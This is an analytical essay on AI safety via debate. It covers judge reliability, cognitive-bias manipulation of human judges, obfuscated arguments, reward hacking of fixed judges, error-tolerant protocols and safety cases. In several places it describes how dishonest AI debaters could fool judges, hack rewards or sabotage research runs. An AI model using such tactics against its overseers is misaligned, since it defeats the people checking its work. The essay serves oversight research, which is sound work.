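These results do not show how long human judges would remain reliable. The judge was an unchanging model from the same family as the debaters, and it only had to decide whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right. People tire, but they can also notice a pattern and become harder to fool. A post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* hypothesises that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. If that is right, replacing model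 judges with people would not be enough.

### How presentation moves human verdicts

The best direct evidence about people comes from an experiment in which no model was trained to win approval. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers wrote a plain version of the debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four known biases in human judgement. They rewrote the true side in some debates and the false side in others, which let them separate the effect of presentation from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people judged one of the resulting 68 debates.

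Biased presentation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the effect of switching the bias from one side to the other, which changed how often people chose a given suspect by about 17 points. The estimates for the four kinds of bias ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

The researchers first showed each debate to six model judges and kept it only if the bias moved at least one of them in the intended direction and none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore don't estimate the effect of an average biased speech. The researchers also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the manipulation. Pointing it out might have reduced the effect, because the 30% of participants who correctly identified the biased side chose it 48% of the time, compared with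 63% for everyone else.

People were also right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first, 63% of the time against 41%. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which that accuser spoke first may have been easier. The laboratory can avoid this by showing the same debate in both orders to different judges.

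A shift of this size would have a large effect over many rounds of training. Suppose a debater defending a wrong answer wins 40% of the time with plain speeches and 48.6% with biased ones, and that each round of training reproduces a style in proportion to how often it wins. If 1% of the speeches are biased at the start, more than half will be biased after 24 rounds. Liu and colleagues instructed their models to use the biases, so their experiment does not show how often models would learn to use them through training. Carro and colleagues summarise a paper on judge hacking by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) as arguing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win.

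### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

People can supply some optimisation pressure themselves, before any system is trained. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. People who understood physics debated puzzles before judges who did not, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, which would require honesty to have a clear advantage.

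The first debates did not reveal it, even with capable judges who spent about an hour. After that, whenever dishonest debaters could win, the team identified how and changed the rules. If debates began to work reliably, the team would try harder to make them fail by running more debates, using harder questions and rewarding anyone who succeeded.

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they had not been able to fix. A dishonest debater could often produce an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

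Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a large number that mathematicians can prove is not prime, although nobody knows its factors. Someone claims that it has no prime factor below a certain size and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but finding out which would require learning something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might recognise this trick. They were more worried by their physics debates, in which they found no reliable way to tell such arguments from honest ones.

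Suppose the argument for a research plan has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and there is time to debate only ten of them. If nobody knows which step is false, the chance that it is among those ten is 1%. In the other 99% of debates, the judge sees ten correct steps, just as she would if the whole argument were sound.

The laboratory's error bound does not cover this failure. The wrong side could win even if the judges answered every final question correctly, and a test that marks only those answers would record no mistakes. The laboratory should also have statisticians review some whole plans and compare their conclusions with the debates' outcomes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol designed to avoid the problem.

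The physics debates also suggest that a 2% error rate may be too high for some honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, even in the last steps of these arguments.

### Measuring judges while training continues

The laboratory needs to test its judges repeatedly during training, on questions from the debates its system is producing at the time. Suppose it plans ten tests. For each test, it draws 200 recent final questions at random, and statisticians who have not seen the verdicts answer them. Before training starts, the laboratory commits to stopping if any test finds six or more mistakes.

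| Judges' true error rate | Chance that one test stops training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 3% | 56% |
| 5% | 94% |

If the error rate stays at 1%, the chance that at least one of the ten tests stops training needlessly is 15%. The rule is good at catching a large deterioration, but passing a test does not confirm the 2% bound, since judges who err on 3% of questions will pass 44% of the time. The laboratory still needs to confirm the bound on the final version of the system with one of the stricter tests, such as one that requires judges to answer 149 questions without a mistake.

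Wang's results show how a threshold for judge failure can be too lenient. One of Wang's measures marks the point at which a judge accepts half of the wrong solutions it would have rejected at the start. In three of four runs with the small model and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, training ended before the judge reached that point, even though the share of wrong solutions it accepted had roughly tripled on average. The laboratory should base its threshold on the error rate its protocol can tolerate, not on the severity of the failure it expects.

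The smaller OLMo judge reached the same point after 15 to 23 steps, so a test every 50 steps would have come too late. Past runs are also a poor guide to how often to test, and a laboratory that relied on a single run could easily space its tests too widely for the next. When the Qwen judge assessed the model with 1.5 billion parameters, it reached that point after 51, 88 and 90 steps in three runs, but did not reach it within 150 steps in a fourth.

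When errors increase, either the judges have become worse or the debates have become harder to judge. The laboratory can tell which by including some debates from before training in each test. It should use different ones each time so that judges do not remember them. If the judges do worse only on the new debates, the debaters have changed. If they do worse on both old and new, they may be tired or careless, and replacing or retraining them might be enough.

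The laboratory must keep the statisticians' answers separate from training. It must not use them as a reward. Nor must it train ten versions of the system and keep the one with the fewest recorded mistakes, because that would select for errors the statisticians also miss. The rule should name the person who settles disputes about the reference answers, and that person should not know how the judges voted. Otherwise a team that wants to continue can turn six mistakes into five by disputing one answer.

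If each reference answer took a day, a single statistician would need about nine years to produce enough for ten tests. At an hour each, the work would take little more than a year, but if statisticians err on 4% of questions at that speed, their mistakes would stop training about four times in five even if the judges were perfect. The laboratory could start with hour-long answers, then send every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements for a longer review.

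The researchers who trained Gemini models by debate suggest checking the judge against a stronger model, kept out of training, when nobody can provide reference answers. This check would reveal only errors that the judge and the stronger model do not share, and training might also lead the system to exploit errors that both make.

Some warning signs require no reference. A rising approval rate is one, although approval also rises when answers improve. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge's written assessments became more superficial and shrank from 3,000 words to 500 when the solver trained without a critic. With the weakened judge, however, assessments became shorter under every protocol, including the one that best preserved the judge's reliability. If its judges start to spend less time on each debate, the laboratory should run the next test sooner, but not treat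 the change as proof that they have failed.

### What a failed search can establish

Before the main training begins, the laboratory could also take plans with known flaws, train a separate system to defend them, and measure how much the judges' error rate rises. It has to reward that system for winning with wrong answers. In the Gemini experiments, researchers only instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but as training continued it began solving the problems correctly despite the instruction, probably because that was an easier way to win approval. A laboratory that tested its judges this way might conclude that they were hard to fool when the system had actually stopped giving wrong answers.

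If the search tries 500 independent arguments and none fools the judges, the laboratory can use the calculation for hidden-answer tests to say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of such arguments would succeed. This shows only that a search of about 500 attempts is likely to fail, and a longer training run could still succeed. For example, if the true share is 0.01%, a search of 500 will miss every successful argument 95% of the time, while a training run that tries 50,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

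Counting attempts is not enough to compare two searches, because a more capable system may produce arguments that a weaker one never would. The 0.6% describes only the weaker system's arguments. Evidence on how much capability matters is mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the system in training. But when Wang compared two pairings chosen in advance, a judge with 3 billion parameters was fooled 3.5 times sooner than one with 7 billion, although the smaller judge had the larger advantage over the model it assessed. Wang tested only twelve pairings, too few to separate the effect of that advantage from the quality of the judge, and in all but one of them the judge was at least as large as the model. The laboratory's judges are supposed to supervise a system that knows more than they do, so the laboratory can't assume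 that a search by a weaker system predicts what the main training run will find.

The laboratory should therefore report a failed search along with the system that ran it, the number of attempts, what earned reward, and any restrictions, such as a word limit. If the laboratory later trains for longer, uses a more capable system or lifts a restriction, it has to search again.

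## Choose a protocol that tolerates errors nobody can locate

So far the laboratory has tried to show that its judges rarely err. It could also choose a training protocol that gives safe results despite some mistakes, which would lower the accuracy it has to prove.

Much theoretical work on debate has aimed to save judges' time, which makes each verdict matter more. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to find the step and 3 to check it. If the judge gets that one check wrong, the wrong side wins the debate.

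### Let the opponent overwrite some answers

Irving proposes a rule that gives Bob more power. Besides arguing against Alice's statement, Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks some of the possible questions. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judges, Bob may replace their answer with any answer he likes. He may mark at most a share ε of questions:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\text{Bob marks } x\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

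Suppose the judges err on at most an ε share of questions. Bob could then mark exactly the questions they get wrong and correct them. If Alice's statement is false, her argument would then fail, provided the procedure gives safe answers when judges make no mistakes. Bob doesn't have to know where the mistakes are, because he can use any overwriting that defeats Alice, and at least one exists: the one that corrects the mistakes. Irving concludes that, if both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win if and only if she had an argument that withstands errors on an ε share of questions.

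For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common final questions and ε is 2%, so Bob may overwrite 20 answers. Alice defends a plan by claiming that most of the 101 schools in an earlier trial delivered the tutoring correctly. The judges answer one question about each school, and she needs at least 51 yes answers.

| Schools that delivered it correctly | Judges' mistakes | Judges' yeses | Yeses after Bob overwrites 20 | Result |
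|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 false yeses | 65 | 45 | Alice loses, and her claim is false |
| 65 | None | 65 | 45 | Alice loses, but her claim is true |
| 92 | 20 false noes | 72 | 52 | Alice wins, and her claim is true |

The judges could give the same 65 yeses in the first two cases, so a protocol that relies only on their answers can't distinguish the cases. Irving's rule rejects both claims, which is safe but makes true claims harder to defend. To be sure of winning, Alice needs a claim that withstands 20 mistakes by the judges as well as 20 overwritten answers, which here means at least 91 schools. An honest argument may therefore have to withstand errors on a fraction 2ε of the questions.

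### A snapshot that decides which answers Bob may overwrite

Bob can't write out his rule in full, because it would need an entry for every question anyone could ask. But if he decided during the debate which questions to mark, he could claim that whatever came up belonged to his 2%. Irving solves this with a form of cross-examination in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without being able to coordinate.

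Once the debaters have the original question, the laboratory saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff. To find out whether Bob may overwrite an answer, the laboratory asks Cliff, then restores Cliff to the saved state after each reply, so his replies can't depend on how the debate is going. The laboratory also draws questions at random from μ and counts how many Cliff marks, to check that he stays within the limit.

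The laboratory can make this count without knowing the right answers or using human judges. On 10,000 questions, a Cliff who marks 2% will mark about 200, give or take 14, while one who marks 3% will mark about 300. But the laboratory must be able to sample from μ, and it may not know how to do that for the natural distribution.

Irving leaves some difficulties unsolved. Cliff has to work out before the debate which of the judges' possible mistakes will matter, and this could be very hard. The laboratory might build Cliff in stages as the debate narrows, but because different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, the laboratory can't simply divide the 2% among the branches. Irving is also unsure what happens when debaters have limited computing power. Bob could then guard only against sets of mistakes that he can describe efficiently. He could mark all questions about large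 control groups, for example, but may have no way to mark mistakes that follow no pattern.

### When every relevant answer fits inside the allowance

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked what kinds of argument could survive the overwriting, and offered a pessimistic analogy. He replaced the judges with a halting oracle, which always correctly determines whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs, so the debaters often can't work out the answer themselves.

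Suppose the debate is about whether one particular program stops, and μ counts all programs equally. Only a tiny share of programs are relevant to this one, so Bob can mark all the relevant ones and overwrite every answer that might help Alice. Unless she can prove her claim without the oracle, she loses, even though the oracle never makes a mistake. Wei Dai noted that this assumes Bob chooses what to mark after seeing the question, and in the snapshot version he does.

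The laboratory could have the same problem. Suppose it reviews 1,000 plans, each leading to 50 final questions. If μ covers all 50,000 questions, Bob may mark 1,000 of them. A debate about one plan uses only 50 of them, so he can overwrite every answer in that debate, and no sound plan will pass.

The laboratory could instead define μ separately for each plan, so that Bob may overwrite only one answer in 50. But it would then have to show that its judges make at most one mistake on every plan. Judges who get everything wrong on 2% of plans and everything right on the rest would meet the original 2% bound but not this one.

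Making Bob choose before he sees the plan would not help either. He could overwrite 1,000 answers across 1,000 plans, and he would have no particular reason to use those changes to correct the judges' mistakes. If each plan depends on at least one answer that he can reverse to defeat it, he could defeat every plan, including the sound ones.

The choice between the natural and induced distributions involves a similar trade-off. A bound on the judges' errors may be easier to defend under the natural distribution, but questions that the debaters invent may be almost absent from it, so Bob could overwrite the answers to all of them. Under the induced distribution, he can overwrite few of the answers that matter, but the laboratory has to show that judges are accurate on questions the debaters selected.

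Wei Dai was unsure how relevant his analogy was, and human questions may be related more often than halting questions are. A principle about control groups bears on hundreds of plans, so an argument from it can draw on many answers. But the question of whether page 48 of one plan describes a waiting list may affect only that plan, and Bob can easily overwrite the few answers that would settle it.

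### Raising the tolerance until the system stops being useful

In his second reply to Wei Dai's question about verifying ε, Irving suggested that developers pick a task, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the system starts to make less progress, and then lower it a little. He conceded that this is not a great option, but expected developers to need this method for several safety settings that reduce what a system can do.

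Suppose the laboratory tries this and finds that Alice wins 88% of debates about sound plans when ε is 2%, 60% when it is 3% and 20% when it is 4%, so it settles on 2%. The laboratory has learned how much spare evidence sound plans tend to have, but not how often its judges are wrong.

This setting is unsafe if the judges' true error rate is 3%, because they may make 30 mistakes on 1,000 questions and Bob can correct only 20. Suppose again that 45 of the 101 schools delivered the tutoring correctly, but the judges wrongly accept another 30. Bob overwrites 20 of their 75 yeses, which leaves Alice with 55, and she wins with a false claim. With ε at 3%, Bob could have overwritten 30, and Alice would have lost with 45.

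Tuning can also produce a tolerance that is too low. Lowering ε makes it easier for Alice to win whether she is right or wrong, so a laboratory that measures progress by the number of plans it approves may count false approvals as progress. It should tune ε on plans whose soundness it already knows, then compare the result with an upper limit on its judges' error rate from a separate test. If the task allows a tolerance of at most 2% but the upper limit from the test is 5%, the laboratory shouldn't rely on the protocol for that task.

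### Conclusions that do not depend on a few sub-claims

Li and colleagues limit how much a conclusion may depend on any few sub-claims, instead of letting Bob overwrite answers. Their example is about published papers. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a method. If a majority doesn't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and checking one at random finds a false claim at least 17 times in 66, or about one time in four. If she says that 50 papers support it, only one claim may be false, and a random check may find it only one time in fifty.

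They extend this calculation to other arguments through a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Let us call a set of sub-claims decisive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, so that the weights in every decisive set B add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

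$$\min_{t\ge 0}\ \sum_i t_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ \ge\ 1\ \text{ for every decisive set } B .$$

When Alice claims 66 papers, any 17 of them form a decisive set. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the other papers get none, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. When she claims 50, each is decisive alone, so each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a decisive set, because correcting them all would reverse her conclusion. Their combined weight is at least 1, so if the total weight is at most ρ, Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. (This ρ is unrelated to the correlation between judges' errors.) Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but not which of them are false.

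Equal weights are not always best. Suppose a conclusion requires both that a trial assigned pupils at random and that most of the 99 papers support its method. Alice claims that the assignment was random and that 66 of the papers support the method. The conclusion fails if the claim about random assignment is false, so that claim gets a weight of 1, which brings the total weight of her 67 claims to 4.9. Bob checks it about 20% of the time. If he picked evenly from the 67 claims, he would check it only 1.5% of the time.

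The full protocol sets a limit ρ on fractional block sensitivity in advance. In each round, Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers them. She loses immediately if her answers don't imply the conclusion she claimed, or if the fractional block sensitivity is above ρ. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim for the next round. After d rounds, the judges answer the remaining question, and Alice wins if their answer matches hers. If her original claim is false, she loses with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. The number of debates needed to catch her therefore grows as $\rho^d$, while checking every final question takes $q^d$ verdicts.

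The table assumes three rounds with 99 sub-claims in each, where checking everything would take 970,299 verdicts.

| Alice's claim in each round | Fractional block sensitivity | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 hold, and she needs a majority | 3.9 | 174 |
| 55 of 99 hold, and she needs a majority | 9.2 | About 2,300 |
| 50 of 99 hold, and she needs a majority | 50 | About 374,000 |
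| All 99 hold, and she needs all of them | 99 | About 2.9 million |

In the last row, checking everything takes less work. A mathematical proof belongs in this row, since one false step can invalidate it. So does an obfuscated argument with 1,000 steps, one of them false. Its sensitivity is 1,000, so Bob can defeat it without finding the flaw, but he can also defeat a sound argument with the same structure. In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have a computer check formal proofs of mathematical sub-claims and debate only the rest.

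### A guarantee about the judges' answers

Like earlier theoretical results on debate, Li and colleagues' guarantee is relative to the judges' answers, which may be false. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers rely on the misconception about large control groups. If the judges share it, they will approve every paper Bob picks, and Alice will win no matter how many debates the laboratory runs.

We can work out how much error by the judges this protocol could withstand. Suppose that, whatever Alice does, the judges err on at most ε of the final questions that Bob's picks lead to. An honest Alice then loses at most ε of her debates. A dishonest Alice has to defend a false final answer in at least $1/\rho^d$ of hers. The judges are wrong on at most ε of the questions, so she loses at least $1/\rho^d-\varepsilon$ of the time. The laboratory can tell the two apart by how often they lose if

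$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}\ >\ 2\varepsilon .$$

With ε at 2%, $\rho^d$ has to be below 25. It is about 15 for two rounds in which Alice claims 66 of 99, so an honest Alice loses at most 2% of the time and a dishonest one at least 4.6%. For three rounds it is about 59, which is too high. The laboratory also can't treat one loss as proof of a false claim. If the judges err on 2% of questions independently, an honest Alice has about a 97% chance of losing at least one of 174 debates.

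Research plans may require even more accurate judges than these examples suggest, because a plan often fails if any essential part fails. If a plan has six essential parts, each with six essential parts of its own, $\rho^d$ is 36, and the judges' error rate would have to be below 1.4%, even on questions that a dishonest debater steered them to.

### Why further progress needs assumptions about human judgement

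Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can obtain people's answers but has no information about how they reach them. This holds even if the checker can see every sub-claim in advance, has an honest Bob to help it, and can choose each question based on earlier answers.

Suppose every step of the argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checker asks the judges at most m questions. Li and colleagues show that some change to the judges' answers will reverse the correct conclusion while changing the checker's chance of accepting the original conclusion by at most $m/\rho^d$. This is because a checker that asks few questions will rarely examine some set of answers that could reverse the conclusion, so it will usually miss a change there. To be right at least 95% of the time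 both before and after the change, the checker needs at least $0.9\rho^d$ questions. For three rounds in which Alice claims 66 of 99, that is 53 questions.

The proof requires the final questions to be different and allows any combination of answers to them. If all the sub-claims led to the same question, one verdict would settle them all. A developer who knew how people's answers to different questions are related might also need fewer verdicts. Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to relax the black-box assumption somewhat.

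*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives an extreme example of such structure. If a low-degree polynomial can represent all the answers, a protocol can check a whole computation with a single query. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once, so checking a random point will almost certainly reveal a false polynomial. This could work for a database, because programmers can convert its entries into such a polynomial. It's hard to see how it would work for human judges, since the random point would usually not correspond to any question a person could read.

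People's answers may have a weaker structure. For example, judges who understand one question about control groups may also understand its variants, so one verdict is evidence about the others. But this is a new modelling assumption that the laboratory would have to test. It could ask judges many variants and see whether their answers change together, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

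### What different protocols mean by stability

Li and colleagues take their condition from prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to handle obfuscated arguments. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim for the next round and earns a reward if she shows that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw, Bob can spread his doubt over all the sub-claims, and Alice cannot show which probability is wrong.

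They call a step ρ-stable if, whenever each answer to a sub-claim has at most an e chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρe chance of being wrong, however the mistakes coincide. Suppose each of Alice's 66 papers has a 10% chance of being false. If the mistakes are independent, she loses her majority about once in 5,000 cases. If they always occur 17 at a time, she can lose it in 39% of cases, 3.9 times the chance that any one paper is false. A shared misconception can make mistakes coincide in this way.

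Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol needs stability to be useful, but its safety doesn't depend on it. A correct argument may lose if it is unstable, but Bob can still do well on average against a dishonest Alice. Their guarantee holds on average over questions, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues obtain a guarantee for each question, with a strategy for Bob that works against any Alice. Anyone who relies on prover-estimator debate should use the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the main theorem. The earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities, whereas the new one uses each sub-claim's overall probability.

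An older condition, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), requires Alice to write out her whole argument, including the probability that people would give each verdict. In the paper's example, she reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob objects, human raters examine that study. Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters, so she can win by correctly predicting a common mistake.

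The protocol requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no verdict's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. Without such a condition, small discrepancies over a long argument could add up to a different conclusion. The number of verdicts needed grows as K², so an argument of 10,000 steps might need on the order of 100 verdicts if K is 10, but as many verdicts as steps if K is 100. These figures leave out a constant factor, which is so large in the published protocol that it requires millions of verdicts even when K is 1.

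This condition deals with small uncertainties in every verdict, but not with a question that the judges get completely wrong. If they say yes 95% of the time and should say yes 5% of the time, δ is 0.9. With K at 2, the bound on the change in the result is then 1.8, which is no limit because a probability can't change by more than 1. The paper lists judges' errors on an unknown subset of questions as an open problem, which Irving later tried to solve with the overwriting rule.

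Chen and colleagues do without a second debater. They call a procedure robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers it uses never changes its conclusion. One AI system commits to a complete list of questions and answers that it can't alter later, and proves that the list leads to its conclusion. The laboratory then asks its judges 2/ε randomly chosen questions from the list, which is 100 questions when ε is 2%. If the judges would disagree with more than 2% of the answers on the list, the chance that they agree with all 100 they check is at most 13%. Disagreement on 2% or fewer wouldn't change the conclusion, because the procedure is robust.

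| Protocol | What the conclusion must withstand | How many verdicts the judges give |
|---|---|---|
| Irving's overwriting rule | Any answers on an ε share of questions | Not yet worked out |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Small changes in the probability of every verdict | Grows as K² |
| Prover-estimator debate, and the protocol of Li and colleagues | A small chance of error in each sub-claim, however the errors coincide | Grows as $\rho^d$ |
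| Chen and colleagues' check of a robust procedure | Changes to an ε share of the answers it uses | About 2/ε |

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. This helps when mistakes are independent, but it can lower the share of mistakes a task tolerates when they fall in the worst places. If a conclusion requires a yes to each of 50 questions, changing one answer, or 2% of the total, is enough to reverse it. If eleven people answer each question and the majority decides, changing six verdicts on the same question is enough, which is only 1.1% of the 550 verdicts. A shared misconception could easily change those six. The laboratory would do better to look for plans whose soundness rests on several independent lines of evidence, so that the conclusion still holds if the judges are wrong about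 one of them.

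## Combine the checks into an argument and decide what it permits

A protocol that tolerates errors still needs an upper limit on how many the judges make, and each check supports a limit only under a further assumption. Testing judges on questions with known answers assumes that unsettled questions are no harder, and comparing judges with statisticians assumes that the statisticians are right. The laboratory therefore has to work out what these incomplete checks support together, and whether that is enough to justify training a system on its judges' verdicts.

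### Predictions in place of a standard

Psychologists have the same difficulty with an anxiety questionnaire, because nobody has a perfect measure of anxiety to compare it with. If they checked it against psychiatrists' ratings, they would then have to check those ratings against something better, and so on without end. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains a method that avoids this problem, called construct validation. A construct is an attribute that people can't observe directly, such as anxiety. The psychologist predicts how it should relate to things that can be observed, then tests those predictions.

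In their invented example, students with high scores on a test sweat more when told they have failed an exam. The test may measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also strike their friends as tense and think less clearly when given electric shocks. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to students' social class and career aims. A psychologist who finds the first pattern but not the second can fairly safely reject ambition as the explanation.

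The laboratory can treat a good result from its judges in the same way. The judges may have matched the answer key because they reason well, or because they learned the same rules of thumb as the statisticians who wrote it. Judges who reason well should also succeed on problems where those rules give the wrong answer.

Successful predictions are stronger evidence when they are varied, because a rival explanation is less likely to account for all of them. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale that psychologists developed by studying psychiatric patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters, and professional actors also scored high. Clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted both results, although it is hard to think of a simple description that fits both groups.

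When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been faulty. When its judges disagree with the statisticians, the laboratory can likewise blame the judges, the statisticians or the way it ran the comparison. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers pursue whichever explanation looks most promising, as long as they test any revised theory on new data. They are stricter with people who use a test to make decisions, as a laboratory does when it trains on its judges' verdicts. In that case the burden of proof is on the test, and a sound negative result is a "stop sign" until someone has explained it.

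### Write out each inference and attack the weakest

Testers who are advised only to collect varied evidence must decide for themselves what to collect first. Kane (1990) complains in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* that they therefore tend to choose whatever is convenient. He proposes that they first write out the reasoning that leads from a score to a decision, including all its assumptions, and then look for evidence on the most doubtful ones. He calls this reasoning the interpretive argument and the case for believing it the validity argument.

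Kane's example is an algebra test that a college uses to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra calculus requires, and that the pass mark is set correctly. It also assumes, probably without saying so, that the remedial course works. If it doesn't, the college will be wrong to send students there, however accurately the test measures their algebra. Kane expects most flaws to be in unstated assumptions like this one, since mistakes in logic are easier to find and fix.

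The laboratory's reasoning has five steps:

1. The judges agreed with the reference answers on a sample of final questions, so they were right about most of them.
2. They are about as accurate on other final questions of the same kind.
3. They will stay that accurate as the debaters continue to train.
4. When the judges answer the final question correctly, the right debater wins.
5. A plan whose defender wins is sound enough to fund.

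Spending the whole budget on more questions for the second step, which are cheap to produce, would not help with the first or fourth step. The first fails if the statisticians share the judges' misconceptions, and the fourth fails if Alice can hide a flaw where neither debater can find it.

### The same structure in the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research in an offline datacentre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. They divide the argument into four claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well; an agent that plays it well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases; that share stays small in use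 because training continues; and the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

Human judgement matters most to the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect a model to stand in for human judges during training, so the judges' systematic errors and the model's errors in imitating the judges must both be limited. They propose checking the judges with trial debates. In fields such as mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with the truth. In other fields, they can at least check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether known biases affect them.

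They attach three doubts, which they call defeaters, to this evidence: accuracy in checkable fields may not carry over to others, judges may have unknown biases, and nobody has established how low the error rate has to be. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, and conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

The fourth claim can help to decide how low the rate of bad actions must be. Buhl and colleagues suggest estimating how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research, then calculating whether the agent could take that many in one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 2% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 50. The average run then contains 20 bad actions. If they occur independently, the chance of at least 50 in one run is less than one in ten million. But an agent that takes 50 bad actions in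 two runs out of five, and none in the others, also averages 20. The developer would therefore need to limit the number of bad actions in each run, or make runs too short to contain 50.

As a further safeguard, they have the developer use the final paper only if it survives several debates in a row. But if all the judges share a bias, the same false paper could survive every debate.

### Five passes that count for little more than one

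Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem in whole bodies of evidence. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten rely on the same false theory of how such systems behave, they can all be wrong. Papers can also share errors because the same AI agents wrote them or their human reviewers have the same biases.

The laboratory's checks could fail together for similar reasons. Suppose it runs five checks, all marked by the same team of statisticians. Each passes 90% of the time if the assumption about the judges is true and 30% of the time if it is false, so a pass is three times as likely when the assumption is true. If the checks are independent, five passes favour the assumption by 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1.

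Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a false assumption escapes all five checks through one shared blind spot, such as a misconception that the judges and the statisticians both hold. In that case, each check still passes 90% of the time. Let s be the chance of such a blind spot and n the number of checks. The ratio in favour of the assumption after n passes is

$$\frac{0.9^n}{s\times 0.9^n+(1-s)\times 0.3^n}=\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/3^n}.$$

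With s at 20% and five passes, the ratio is 4.9 to 1. As n grows, the term with $3^n$ approaches zero and the ratio approaches 1/s, so more checks of the same kind cannot raise it above 5 to 1.

| Chance that a false assumption escapes every check | Ratio after five passes | Highest ratio any number of passes can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 to 1 | No limit |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 20% | 4.9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
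| 50% | 2.0 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Measuring each check separately would not reveal the problem. When s is 20%, a single check passes 42% of the time if the assumption is false. A laboratory that knew this figure but treated the checks as independent would calculate a ratio of about 45 to 1, nine times the correct value.

A sixth check of the same kind would raise the ratio from 4.92 to 4.97, while one with the same pass rates but without the blind spot would triple it to almost 15. For questions about control groups, computer simulations of trials could serve as such a check.

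Choosing s is difficult because the checks can't reveal a blind spot they all share. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, and with what probabilities. Drawing one would at least show the laboratory that five of its results depend on the same statisticians. Comparing checks two at a time is not enough, because evidence can be connected without any pair being correlated. If someone tosses two coins and notes whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help to predict either of the others, but any two determine the third.

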